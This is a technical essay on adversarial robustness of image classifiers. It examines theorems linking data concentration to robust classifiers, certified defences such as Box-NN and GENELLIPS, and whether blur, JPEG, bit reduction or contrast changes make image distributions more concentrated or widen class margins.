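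Their classifier's boundary is at a distance of 0.1, where class 1 ends. An attacker with a budget ε of up to 0.1 can change the predicted label for a fraction ε/0.1 of class 1. In high dimensions, almost none of class 2 is close to the boundary, so the robust risk is about 5ε if the classes are equally common. That is 5 per cent at ε = 0.01 and 50 per cent at ε = 0.1, when all of class 1 is vulnerable.

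A better choice of regions gives a much stronger result. In 100 dimensions, only about one ten-thousandth of the sphere lies within 1.2 of P. If S₁ is the small cap around P and S₂ is everything further than 1.2 from P, the regions are 1.1 apart. The second theorem then gives a classifier with a robust risk of about 0.0001 at a budget of 0.5. Class 2 is spread over nearly the entire sphere, but almost none of it lies near class 1.

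In their other example, the classes overlap. The images lie in a box whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Class 1 is a thin slab in which the first coordinate is within e^(−α)/2 of zero, and class 2 is a slab of the same thickness in the second coordinate. The slabs cross in the middle of the box, where no classifier can tell the classes apart. Few images lie there, and the theorem bounds the robust risk by e^(−α)/2 + 2ε. With α = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is 2.3 per cent.

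At α = 5, each slab takes up 0.34 per cent of the box, which is small but not exponentially small. Under the paper's formula, a slab has a positive concentration exponent only if α exceeds the dimension n. The classifier is still robust at α = 5. This doesn't contradict the paper's first theorem, which assumes the images are away from the edge of the space. Here the images lie against the walls of the box, and the attacker cannot push them through.

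### Existing and being findable

The second theorem defines its classifier in terms of the regions S_k, and for photographs, most of the difficulty is finding those regions. Pal and colleagues note that the sets of images that clearly show cats or clearly show dogs may be very complex, and that a network can approximate these sets well enough to classify ordinary images while remaining easy to attack. They consider their results compatible with earlier proofs that robust classifiers can be computationally hard to find.

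Researchers have proved that the search for a robust classifier can fail in several ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states an informal theorem about statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages. For some problems, no such algorithm can find a robust classifier efficiently, even though one exists, there are enough data in principle to identify it, and finding a non-robust classifier is computationally easy.

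Limited data can also prevent us from learning a robust classifier. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. Their experiments on datasets including CIFAR-10 also suggest that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance.

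Training can produce a non-robust network even when a robust network of the same kind exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves this for two-layer networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, when the training points are nearly at right angles to one another. If gradient flow reaches zero loss, it converges to a network that very small perturbations can cause to misclassify every training example. The result holds wherever training starts, and a single perturbation, computed from the training data alone, works against every network that training might reach.

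None of these results is about photographs in particular, but each describes a way in which step 4 of the argument can fail.

### Are photographs strongly concentrated?

In their conference slides, Pal and colleagues claim that the impossibility results are "vacuous" for natural data. They reason that people classify photographs correctly even after small ℓ2 changes, so a robust classifier exists, and by the first theorem the photographs must be concentrated. But the example of static shows that this kind of concentration is too weak to establish much.

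They argue for strong concentration on the grounds that a small change to a picture of a dog, say of size 0.1, is unlikely to turn it into a picture of a cat. This is plausible, but it supports a separation of 0.1, which by the second theorem gives robustness only at a budget of 0.05. The argument is also partly circular, because accepting that people judge slightly altered photographs correctly already means accepting that a robust classifier exists, namely a person. The theorem would add more if someone could establish the separation without relying on human judgement.

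Pal and colleagues apply the second theorem to real images once, using the CIFAR-10 test set. They treat its 10,000 photographs as the entire distribution, each with equal probability. They then rank the photographs by distance to their nearest neighbour, keep the most isolated ones, and calculate how far apart these are. For each number of photographs kept, the theorem guarantees that a classifier exists with a certain robust risk at a certain budget.

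As they acknowledge, the result holds only for those 10,000 images. Nearly any finite collection of images would pass the same test. Suppose we generate 10,000 images of static and label them at random. In 3,072 dimensions, even the closest two would typically be about 21 apart in ℓ2, so some classifier would label all of them correctly at a perturbation budget of 10, but it would do no better than chance on new images of static. We therefore can't use the test to distinguish a learnable separation between classes from the empty space around individual samples.

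Later work has not closed this gap. *Concave Certificates* (2026) derives a condition, "exact concentration", that is necessary and sufficient for robustness. But the condition applies to a given classifier on a given finite sample, so it cannot show that a robust classifier exists for images outside that sample. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the existing theorems give no practical way to check whether a real dataset is strongly concentrated, or to find the regions where it is concentrated.

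### Classifiers built on the theory

Three papers turn the theory into working classifiers, each by assuming a simple shape for the regions. They provide certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's answer for a given image stays the same throughout some region around it, but none of them verifies that raw photographs are strongly concentrated. Certified accuracy at a budget is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at that budget.

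#### Subspaces

The classifier in the 2023 paper assumes that the images of each class lie near a flat, low-dimensional subspace. It approximates a test image as a weighted sum of a few training images, identifies the training images that matter to this approximation, and returns their majority label. Pal and colleagues prove that this set of training images stays the same while the test image stays inside a certain polyhedron, a region with flat sides. A large perturbation in a harmless direction can leave the image inside the polyhedron.

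They tested the method on MNIST digits, each scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1. With 10,000 training images, it labelled about 97 per cent of 100 test digits correctly. They compared it with randomized smoothing, a standard method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of a network's answers. They attacked the smoothed network with perturbations that stayed inside the subspace method's polyhedra. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below 10 per cent, the level of guessing, at a perturbation budget of about 0.06. Its accuracy under attack fell below 10 per cent at about 0.4, while the subspace classifier remained at about 97 per cent.

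This comparison favours the subspace classifier, since its answer cannot change inside its own polyhedra. It does show that these regions contain perturbations that defeat a conventional defence, and people can still recognise most of the attacked digits. When the attacker may leave the polyhedron, a standard attack that only queries the subspace classifier's answers can find adversarial examples for it. Randomized smoothing was also applied to the subspace classifier to obtain ordinary ℓ2 certificates.

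For CIFAR-10, they used neural network features instead of pixels and observed similar behaviour, but they left open whether an attacker could exploit the feature network. They also conceded that real datasets may not have the subspace structure.

#### Boxes

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, consider an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The attacker's budget is the number of values changed, known as the ℓ0 distance. They rename concentration "localization", to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, and drop n from the definition, so the volume must be at most C·e^(−ε). They also prove that strong localization guarantees that a robust classifier exists under any distance, since the proof above needs only the triangle inequality, which every distance satisfies.

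Their necessary condition is weak at realistic perturbation budgets. If some classifier is robust to changes in ε values, one class must have almost all of its images in a volume of at most C·e^(−ε²/n), where C = 1/(1 − V) and V is the volume of the label's region in the unit cube. They infer that ImageNet is localized because people are not confused by a few altered pixels, though they note that the parameters are unknown. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Altering ten pixels changes up to 30 values, and at ε = 30 the factor e^(−ε²/n) is about 0.994. A class that fills 99 per cent of the cube would therefore meet the condition.

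The classifier, Box-NN, stores a set of labelled boxes, each of which gives a permitted range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted ranges, and the image receives the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1. Suppose the nearest box is 5 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 40 pixels away. Each altered pixel reduces this difference of 35 by at most 2, so altering 17 or fewer pixels cannot change the label.

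To train Box-NN, Pal and colleagues place boxes around randomly chosen training images and adjust the edges by gradient descent. They report the median certified radius, the largest number of altered pixels at which certified accuracy is still at least 50 per cent. On MNIST it is 13 pixels, compared with 8 to 12 for four earlier methods. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, it is 22 pixels, compared with 16 for the one earlier method tested there. Earlier methods were more accurate than Box-NN on lightly altered images. Pal and colleagues also found the boxes difficult to train on more complicated datasets. MNIST digits are mostly plain black and white, so boxes may suit them unusually well.

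#### Gaussian clusters

Emmanouilidis and colleagues assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and spread. A Gaussian's probability and volume inside an ellipsoid have exact formulas, so the conditions for strong localization become calculable. (Their printed condition on δ has its inequality reversed, since a region that contains a share F of a class requires δ to be at least 1 − F.)

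However, ellipsoids are a poor choice of region in high dimensions. Take two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and place their centres 8 apart. A classifier that divides the space halfway between the centres has a robust risk of 0.13 per cent at a budget of 1. But a ball that holds 95 per cent of either class has a radius of about 57, so the two balls overlap almost completely, γ is close to 1, and the theorem with ellipsoids guarantees nothing. If S_k instead contains every point on class k's side that is at least 1 from the dividing plane, the proof bounds the robust risk at 0.27 per cent, even though these regions have infinite volume.

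Their classifier, ELLIPS, avoids the problem because it does not use the theorem's construction. It scores each class by the image's distance from the class centre, scaled by the class's spread, and corrects for how common the class is. The gap between the two best scores gives a certified radius. For the two Gaussians above, this radius is exactly the distance to the dividing plane. In experiments on artificial Gaussian data, ELLIPS consistently certified more points than the bound 1 − δ − γ from the earlier theory.

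Photographs are not Gaussian in pixel space, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues first pass them through an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. They start from FARE-4, an encoder other researchers had trained against adversarial examples, and train additional layers to shape the features of each class into a Gaussian cluster. The full system, which they call GENELLIPS, correctly classifies 90.1 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The table gives its certified accuracy next to that of the best competing method in their comparison.

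| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | GENELLIPS | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 45.7% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 31.1% | 42.2% |

The best competitor on ImageNet, DensePure, cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. It takes about 36 minutes per image, compared with under 3 minutes for GENELLIPS.

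These percentages are less secure than "certified" suggests because they depend on an estimate. To convert a radius in feature space into one in pixel space, the authors divide it by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the encoder stretches small changes near the image. They estimate this constant with a method called CLEVER. If the true constant is twice the estimate, the true radius is half the reported one.

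The features also have to be close to Gaussian. The paper proves that certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2), where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the true distribution of the features departs from the fitted one. A divergence of 0.02 could reduce accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.5 by up to 50. As evidence that the features are Gaussian, the paper reports that every class passes Mardia's test, which checks for asymmetry and heavy or light tails, but passing this test does not limit the divergence.

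Even if the clusters are perfectly Gaussian, they result from training the encoder to separate the classes using their labels. Well-separated features would imply separated photographs only if the encoder stretched distances by at most a known factor across the whole image space, and CLEVER estimates that factor only around individual images.

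## Does simplifying images concentrate their distribution?

Blur concentrates an image distribution by an enormous factor, which is the same whatever the images show. Lowering the contrast also concentrates the distribution, but it gives no protection. Step 1 of the argument is therefore true for blur, but it lends little support to the later steps. For downsampling, JPEG and coarser pixel values, whether the distribution becomes more concentrated depends on how we measure volume.

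### How blur changes volume and density

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a blur replaces them with 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂. The blur keeps the sum of the two values and halves their difference, so it squashes the square of all possible images, which has area 1, into a diamond of area ½. The same probability now covers half the area, so the density doubles. A class spread evenly over the square has U_c = 1 before the blur and U_c = 2 after it.

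Any invertible linear map likewise multiplies every volume by the absolute value of its determinant and divides every density by the same number. For a filter, Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) shows that the determinant is the product of the frequency responses, which are the factors by which the filter multiplies each wave pattern. The two-pixel blur has a response of 1 for the flat pattern and ½ for the alternating one, so its determinant is ½.

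*Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (Heinonen, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes Gaussian blur as a process that splits the image into wave patterns with the discrete cosine transform, weakens higher-frequency patterns more, and transforms the result back into an image. With a standard deviation σ of 1 pixel, a wave 32 pixels long keeps 98 per cent of its strength, a wave 4 pixels long keeps 29 per cent, and the finest checkerboard keeps less than 0.03 per cent.

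The product of all the responses follows from an average.

1. A pattern with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ along the two sides of the image has the response exp(−σ²(ω₁² + ω₂²)/2).
2. Each frequency ranges evenly from 0 to π, so ω₁² and ω₂² each average π²/3.
3. The logarithm of the response therefore averages −σ²π²/3 per pixel, or −3.29 for σ = 1.
4. One 32 × 32 channel has 1,024 pixels, so blur multiplies its volume by roughly e^(−3370).

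The exact figure depends on how the software samples the bell curve and treats the edges of the image. For example, the version Heinonen and colleagues use gives about e^(−3213). For all three colour channels, step 3 gives a factor of about 10^(−4389), so U_c rises by a factor of about 10⁴³⁸⁹.

This confirms step 1 for blur. If a region holds 99 per cent of a class and has volume C·e^(−nε), its blurred copy holds 99 per cent of the blurred class and has volume C·e^(−n(ε + 3.29)). But the calculation doesn't depend on what the images show, so blur concentrates static as much as photographs.

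Static also shows how little this concentration can help. If one class is spread evenly over the darker half of the 3,072-dimensional cube and another over the brighter half, each has U_c = 2. The corrected theorem of Shafahi and colleagues then implies that any classifier leaves at least 98.6 per cent of one class misclassified or open to attack at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Blurring makes U_c so large that the theorem guarantees nothing for budgets below about 57, which is more than the cube's diagonal.

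The blurred images are no safer, however. As with pooling, the theorem still applies to f(T(x)), so for at least 98.6 per cent of the images in one class, some unblurred image within a distance of 1 gets the wrong label. Blurring cannot increase distances, so the blurred versions of the two images are also at most 1 apart. An attacker who changes the blurred image directly can therefore cause the same error within the same distance.

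### When the output is discrete or has fewer dimensions

The determinant is only useful if T is invertible, and even a simple blur may not be. A blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ erases an alternating pattern if the row has an even number of pixels and its ends are joined. The response to that pattern is zero, so the determinant, which is the product of all the responses, is also zero. The blurred images then have zero volume and U_c is infinite, even though the blur has removed only one of n patterns.

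Downsampling removes many patterns. Average pooling over 2 × 2 blocks reduces an image from 3,072 values to 768, and volumes in these two spaces are no more comparable than an area and a length. If we enlarge the pooled images to their original size by repeating pixels, their distribution has zero volume in the original cube, whatever the images show.

Pooling can make a distribution more or less concentrated, as measured in the smaller space. It raises the density peak of static enormously. But if we build each image by repeating each of 768 static values over a 2 × 2 block, the distribution has an infinite peak in the large cube, and pooling reduces it to 1. Step 1 can therefore fail for downsampling.

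Pal and colleagues' two thin slabs show the same problem. If T discards the value in which class 1 is thin, that class fills the whole remaining box. If T also discards the value in which class 2 is thin, the two classes become identical.

JPEG raises a further difficulty because U_c is infinite at every quality setting, even those at which nobody could see a difference. The cosine transform of each block acts like a rotation, so it leaves volumes unchanged. But the encoder then rounds the coefficients, so only a finite number of images can come out, and a finite set of points has zero volume.

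Counting possible images makes more sense for such outputs. A coefficient with a step of 16 has about a sixteenth as many levels as one with a step of 1. If the step is large enough that the coefficient always rounds to zero, JPEG in effect removes a dimension. If this happens to 50 of the 64 coefficients in every block, a 32 × 32 channel keeps 224 of its 1,024 dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues suggest that such steps measure images in fewer dimensions. That description fits JPEG when it removes coefficients, but not bit-depth reduction, which keeps all 3,072 values and makes each one coarser.

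Reducing each pixel value from 8 bits to 3 cuts the number of possible images from 256ⁿ to 8ⁿ, a factor of 32ⁿ, or about 10⁴⁶²⁴ for n = 3,072. The remaining images still form a grid across the whole cube. If each coarse level replaces 32 fine ones, a class of random static that used all 256ⁿ images equally often will use all 8ⁿ equally often, so it is spread as evenly over the available images as before.

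The random noise that gives volume to images on a thin surface also turns discrete values back into a density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained all their image models with such noise. If we spread each 3-bit value evenly over the interval it represents, the density of the static returns to 1.

The result depends on the noise width. For the earlier images that store each of 1,536 values twice, halving the noise width multiplies the density peak by 2¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁴⁶², even though the images haven't changed. A value of U_c for compressed images therefore means little without the units and the noise used to compute it.

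Even ordinary blur has this problem in practice. After a blur with σ = 1, the finest checkerboard has an amplitude of at most about 0.0001, while neighbouring 8-bit levels are about 0.004 apart, so saving the blurred image as an ordinary 8-bit file destroys most of that pattern. The e^(−3370) calculation includes differences far too small for such a file to store.

### Shrinking everything

A distribution can also become concentrated simply because all its images move closer together. Pal and colleagues show this in their 2024 paper with static spread evenly over a smaller cube, in which every value runs from 0 to a. A region that holds a share 1 − δ of this distribution can have a volume as small as (1 − δ)·aⁿ. In their notation, the distribution is localized with exponent

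n·log(1/a) + log(1/(1 − δ)).

For n = 3,072 and δ = 0.01, the exponent is about 324 at a = 0.9 and about 2,129 at a = 0.5. So shrinking the cube makes the distribution look much more favourable to robustness.

Concentration of measure doesn't have to change, as Pal and colleagues show for the ℓ0 distance. If a set holds at least half of the distribution, the share of images that need more than t changed values to reach it is at most 2·exp(−t²/n), whatever the value of a. The earlier figure of 128 changes for 99 per cent of images therefore applies in a small cube as well as a large one.

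If the attacker has a fixed ℓ2 budget, shrinking the cube makes robustness worse. The table extends the earlier example of two classes that each fill half of a smaller cube. The third column gives the budget below which the theorem guarantees nothing when applied directly in the unit cube. The last column applies the theorem after stretching the smaller cube to side 1, as before. It gives the share of at least one class that any classifier must misclassify or leave open to attack at a budget of 1.

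| Side a | Density peak of each class | No direct guarantee below | Guaranteed share after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 98.6% |
| 0.9 | 7 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 10.1 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 10⁹²⁵ | 26 | over 99.9999% |

As *a* falls, the classes become more concentrated and the direct theorem places a weaker limit on their robustness. They also become easier to attack, because a budget of 1 covers a larger part of the distance between any two images.

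Halving the contrast of every image moves each pixel value halfway towards 0.5, which shifts and shrinks the distribution exactly as in the last row. If the attacker changes the low-contrast image, the same budget is now twice as large relative to the distances between images. If the attacker changes the original, halving the contrast doesn't help either, because a classifier could have done that itself.

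### Removing variation that the label does not need

Unlike a change of contrast, blur shrinks some patterns much more than others. Whether this improves robustness depends on which patterns distinguish the classes.

Suppose 32 × 32 colour images belong to either a "dark" or a "bright" class. Each colour value is a base of 0.4 in dark images or 0.6 in bright ones, plus independent random texture of up to 0.3 in either direction. The class centres are 0.2 × √3072 ≈ 11.1 apart in ℓ2, and two images from the same class are typically 13.6 apart.

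Two other classes could have the same texture but equal brightness. Underneath the texture, the pixel values in one class alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 in a fine checkerboard, and the other class has the opposite checkerboard. The distances are the same as for the dark and bright classes.

| Images | Between class centres | Within a class | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either pair, original | 11.1 | 13.6 | none |
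| Either pair, contrast halved | 5.5 | 6.8 | × 10^(−925) |
| Dark and bright, blurred with σ = 1 | 11.1 | 3.8 | × 10^(−4389) |
| Checkerboards, blurred with σ = 1 | under 0.003 | 3.8 | × 10^(−4389) |

Blur reduces the volume of all four classes by the same factor. It removes most of the irrelevant texture from the dark and bright classes without changing the distance between them, but it removes almost everything that distinguishes the two checkerboard classes. An attacker who changes the checkerboards after they are blurred can turn one class into the other with a change of only about 0.001. Even without an attacker, rounding to 8 bits would make the two hard to tell apart.

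A better test is therefore whether a simplification shrinks the variation within classes more than the differences between them. Changing the contrast doesn't affect the ratio of the two. Blur improves the ratio if coarse patterns distinguish the classes, but worsens it if fine patterns do.

This test can also mislead when T is complicated. A map that sent every photograph of a cat to one fixed image and every photograph of a dog to another would pass it perfectly, but the map would itself be a classifier that an attacker could target like any other.

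Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022) had to guard against this kind of collapse in *When Less Is More*. Their method, SimpleBits, trains a network to simplify images while preserving whatever a classifier needs to learn the labels. They update the classifier on the simplified images and check whether the update improves its predictions on the originals. If they had rewarded only accuracy on the simplified images, the network could have turned each class into a single example.

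One test used CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with horizontal or vertical stripes, with the stripe direction as the label. The trained network erased nearly everything except the tips of the vertical stripes, which are enough to tell the two directions apart. Blur and JPEG use no labels, so they cannot adapt to the task in this way.

### File size as a measure of simplicity

Nobody can calculate the volume that real photographs occupy, so researchers often measure simplicity by how many bits an image needs, such as the size of its losslessly compressed file. Serrà and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compress an image, leave out the file header and divide the number of bits by the number of values in the image. They tried PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, which can give different sizes for the same image.

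Heinonen and colleagues blurred photographs from TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 images, and compressed them as PNG files. As they increased σ from 0.3 pixels to the full width of the image, the file size fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of σ, so each doubling of σ removed a similar amount, about 13 per cent of the total fall. They wanted to train classifiers that cope with noisy or blurry photographs, and they used the loss of file size as a guide to how much less certain the training label should become.

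File size behaves very differently from volume. According to the determinant, the fall in log-volume is proportional to σ², so doubling σ quadruples it. In bits, a blur with σ = 1 would save about 4.7 per value and a blur with σ = 2 about 19, but an ordinary pixel value has only 8 bits. Such figures can arise because, as Shannon explained, the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the units and can be negative, unlike the length of a file.

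Compressed size is also a property of a single image, whereas concentration is a property of a whole class. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) treats compressed size as an approximation to an image's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A class made up of copies of one image of random static has large files but no volume. Plain grey images have tiny files, but the class includes black and white, which lie at opposite corners of the cube.

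File sizes can still put an upper limit on how many images a class contains. A lossless compressor must produce a different file for every image, and fewer than 2^(L+1) files have at most L bits. Suppose PNG stores 99 per cent of a class of 3,072-value images in at most 4 bits per value. These images then make up less than about 10^(−3698) of all possible 8-bit images. The true share could be far smaller, and the limit doesn't measure the distance between classes. Lowering the contrast can also reduce file size. For an image of random static, halving the contrast merges the 256 levels into about 128 and saves one bit per value.

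### Bits under a generative model

The other common measure uses a generative model, a network trained to estimate the probability density of images. A higher density means fewer bits. Schirrmeister and colleagues use Glow, a model that turns images into simple random numbers through a chain of invertible steps. Glow calculates density with the same rule as for blur, by tracking how much each step stretches or shrinks volume. They trained it on 80 million small photographs and report its results in bits per dimension (bits per stored value). A black image scores lowest, and detailed photographs score high.

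This number is the density that one model assigns to one image, not the peak density of the image's class or the volume the class occupies. The results of Nalisnick and colleagues show how much these quantities can differ. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers it had never seen. The photographs needed 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.39. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph.

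House numbers can have such densities and still be very improbable under the model. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that probability is density integrated over a region, and a region of simple images can be extremely small. They attribute the difference in density partly to the house numbers' lower variance. Reducing the contrast of images also raised their density under the model, so bits per dimension, like volume, can indicate greater concentration when the images have only lost contrast.

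Pooling has a similar effect. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrà and colleagues started with random noise, repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels and enlarged the result to its original size. They used it to support their finding that a model can assign higher densities to simpler inputs, even ones unlike its training data.

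The most useful evidence from SimpleBits compares simplification methods at equal numbers of bits. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained classifiers on simplified versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and tested them on the original images. Stronger simplification lowered accuracy, most of all on CIFAR-10. Gaussian blur and JPEG also reduced the bits per dimension, but at a similar number of bits they gave lower accuracy than SimpleBits's trained simplification network, because they had removed more of what the classifier needed.

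## Does the margin between classes grow?

Simplifying the images does not widen the margin of the best possible classifier, because some classifier of the original images could already be as robust. If the attacker changes the image after a blur, even the best classifier may do worse. But training rarely finds that classifier, and the one it does find can have a wider margin when T removes patterns that would have misled it. Rounding pixel values is a separate case because it can remove a small change completely.

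### Attacks before and after the simplification

Suppose the attacker changes the original image x, and T then simplifies the result. The classifier f fails on x if some image x′ within ε of x gets a wrong label f(T(x′)). Since f(T(x)) is itself a classifier of original images, its robust risk is at least R, the lowest robust risk that any such classifier can reach. This holds for every f.

An exact Gaussian blur is invertible, so the two optimal risks are equal. Let g be the best classifier of the original images, and let f undo the blur and then apply g, so that f(z) = g(T⁻¹(z)). Then f(T(x)) = g(x) for every image x, so f(T(x)) also has robust risk R. This f may be hard for a network to learn, because undoing a blur with σ = 1 means amplifying the finest checkerboard pattern more than 3,000 times.

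If T merges images from different classes, the lowest achievable risk rises. Suppose one class consists of the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) and the other of (0.4, 0.6). Averaging the two pixels turns both images into 0.5, and if the classes are equally common, every classifier then has a risk of at least 50 per cent.

Now suppose the attacker has the same budget but changes T(x) instead of x. Blur never increases distances in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, so if an image x′ within ε of x fools f(T(x)), an attacker who acts after the blur can simply submit T(x′). This gives

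R ≤ best risk with attacks before T ≤ best risk with attacks after T.

The second inequality can be strict, because an attacker who acts after the blur can add fine patterns that no blurred image contains. The earlier two-pixel blur, which halves the difference between the pixels, turns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) into (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). Their ℓ2 distance falls from 0.28 to 0.14, so the best possible margin falls from 0.14 to 0.07. If the attacker must act before the blur, the best possible margin is still 0.14.

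The second inequality does not hold for rounding, which can increase distances. Values of 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.1 apart, but rounding to one bit per value turns them into 0 and 1. An attacker who acts after rounding then needs a change of 0.5 to reach the midpoint, while one who acts before rounding still needs only 0.05.

### How far apart are the classes in real datasets?

If the classes in real datasets were already far enough apart, blur could do little to improve robustness, even in principle. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training image and each test image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances for the training images and for the test images in each dataset. Restricted ImageNet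 contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Test to training | Training to training | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances are more than twice the usual budget, so an attacker with that budget cannot move images from two classes to the same point.

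Yang and colleagues prove that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class has zero robust risk at any budget below r. This is close to Pal and colleagues' theorem on strong concentration when the classes do not overlap. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

These measurements cover finite sets of images, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish perfect robustness on the underlying distribution. But they found no test image close to a training image of another class, which suggests that such pairs are rare. As with Pal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the distances do not prove that a classifier can learn the classes, because randomly labelled static would also be widely separated.

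*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an image can be nearer to another class than to the other examples of its own. A nearest-neighbour classifier would misclassify that image. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that classes in Tiny ImageNet are also separated under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but it measures distances between features that trained networks extract, not between pixels.

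Nobody seems to have published the same measurements for blurred or compressed images. By the argument above, a blur cannot increase CIFAR-10's smallest distance of 0.212. It could reduce it a lot, because the ℓ∞ distance between two images depends only on the value that differs most. If two images differed by 0.212 in only one isolated pixel, a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 would cut the distance to about 0.034. That is barely above the usual budget, and the guarantee needs twice the budget. The same blur would barely change a broad, smooth difference. Repeating the nearest-neighbour search on blurred copies of a dataset would measure the effect for that dataset.

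At the usual budgets, however, the image classes are already far enough apart, and trained networks don't make use of the gap. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 93.8 per cent of test images correctly, but none under an attack with budget 0.031. The best result came from combining TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the network's output when an image is altered slightly, with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. This network was 84.7 per cent accurate on unaltered images and 52.3 per cent under attack.

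Much of the remaining gap comes from poor generalization. Under attack, a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training) was about 93 per cent accurate on its training images but only 43.5 per cent accurate on test images.

*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found a similar mismatch when adding noise to training images. Under the separation theory, accuracy should peak when the noise level matches the class separation distance, but on CIFAR-10 the best level was less than a fifth of that distance. So if simplification helps with step 3, it must do so by changing which classifier training produces.

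### Removing many weak clues

A simple linear classifier shows how removing information can widen a margin. Suppose images have 1,001 coordinates, and two classes are centred at μ and −μ. The first coordinate of μ is 1, and the other 1,000 are 0.05 each. The first coordinate is strong evidence of the class, while the others are individually weak evidence that adds up.

The mean-difference classifier computes the weighted sum μ·x and chooses the class by its sign. At the centre μ, the sum is 1² + 1,000 × 0.05² = 3.5. The classifier's margins there depend on how much an attacker can reduce this sum per unit of perturbation.

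- In ℓ2, the best attack moves directly against μ, which has length √3.5. The margin is 3.5/√3.5 ≈ 1.87.
- In ℓ∞, the best attack lowers every coordinate by the same amount. A change of 0.01 in each lowers the sum by 0.01 × (1 + 1,000 × 0.05) = 0.51, so the margin is 3.5/51 ≈ 0.069.

If T deletes the 1,000 weak coordinates, the classifier uses only the first one, and its margin is 1 in both norms. The ℓ∞ margin has grown nearly fifteenfold, and the ℓ2 margin has shrunk by almost half. Before the deletion, an ℓ∞ attacker could make a tiny change to all 1,000 weak coordinates at once, and the signal in each was also tiny. In ℓ2, these changes count together toward the attacker's limit, so keeping the weak coordinates increases the margin.

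Real images also vary around the centre of their class. In the table, every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| | All coordinates | Strong coordinate only |
|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 3.1% | 15.9% |
| Robust risk at ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | 30.6% | 17.1% |
| Robust risk at ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | 80% | 18.4% |
| Robust risk at ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 8.5% | 30.9% |

Removing the weak coordinates lowers the robust risk only when the ℓ∞ budget exceeds about 0.033. Below that, the lost accuracy outweighs the benefit of the wider margin. The composition argument still holds, because a classifier of the original images could leave out the weak coordinates without T, although the mean-difference rule uses them.

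An earlier paper, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), studies a similar model in which the ordinary classifier gives a weight of 1 to the strong feature and a small weight η to every weak one. It proves that even adversarial training can return this classifier if someone has altered the training data in a particular way.

Tsipras and colleagues proposed, based on a related model, that accuracy and robustness may be incompatible. Yang and colleagues reply that the model's classes overlap, unlike those in the datasets they measured. They add that the impossibility result needs a budget at least twice the strength of a weak feature, or 0.1 in the example here. An attacker with that budget can reverse every weak feature, but Yang and colleagues consider ordinary budgets much too small for this.

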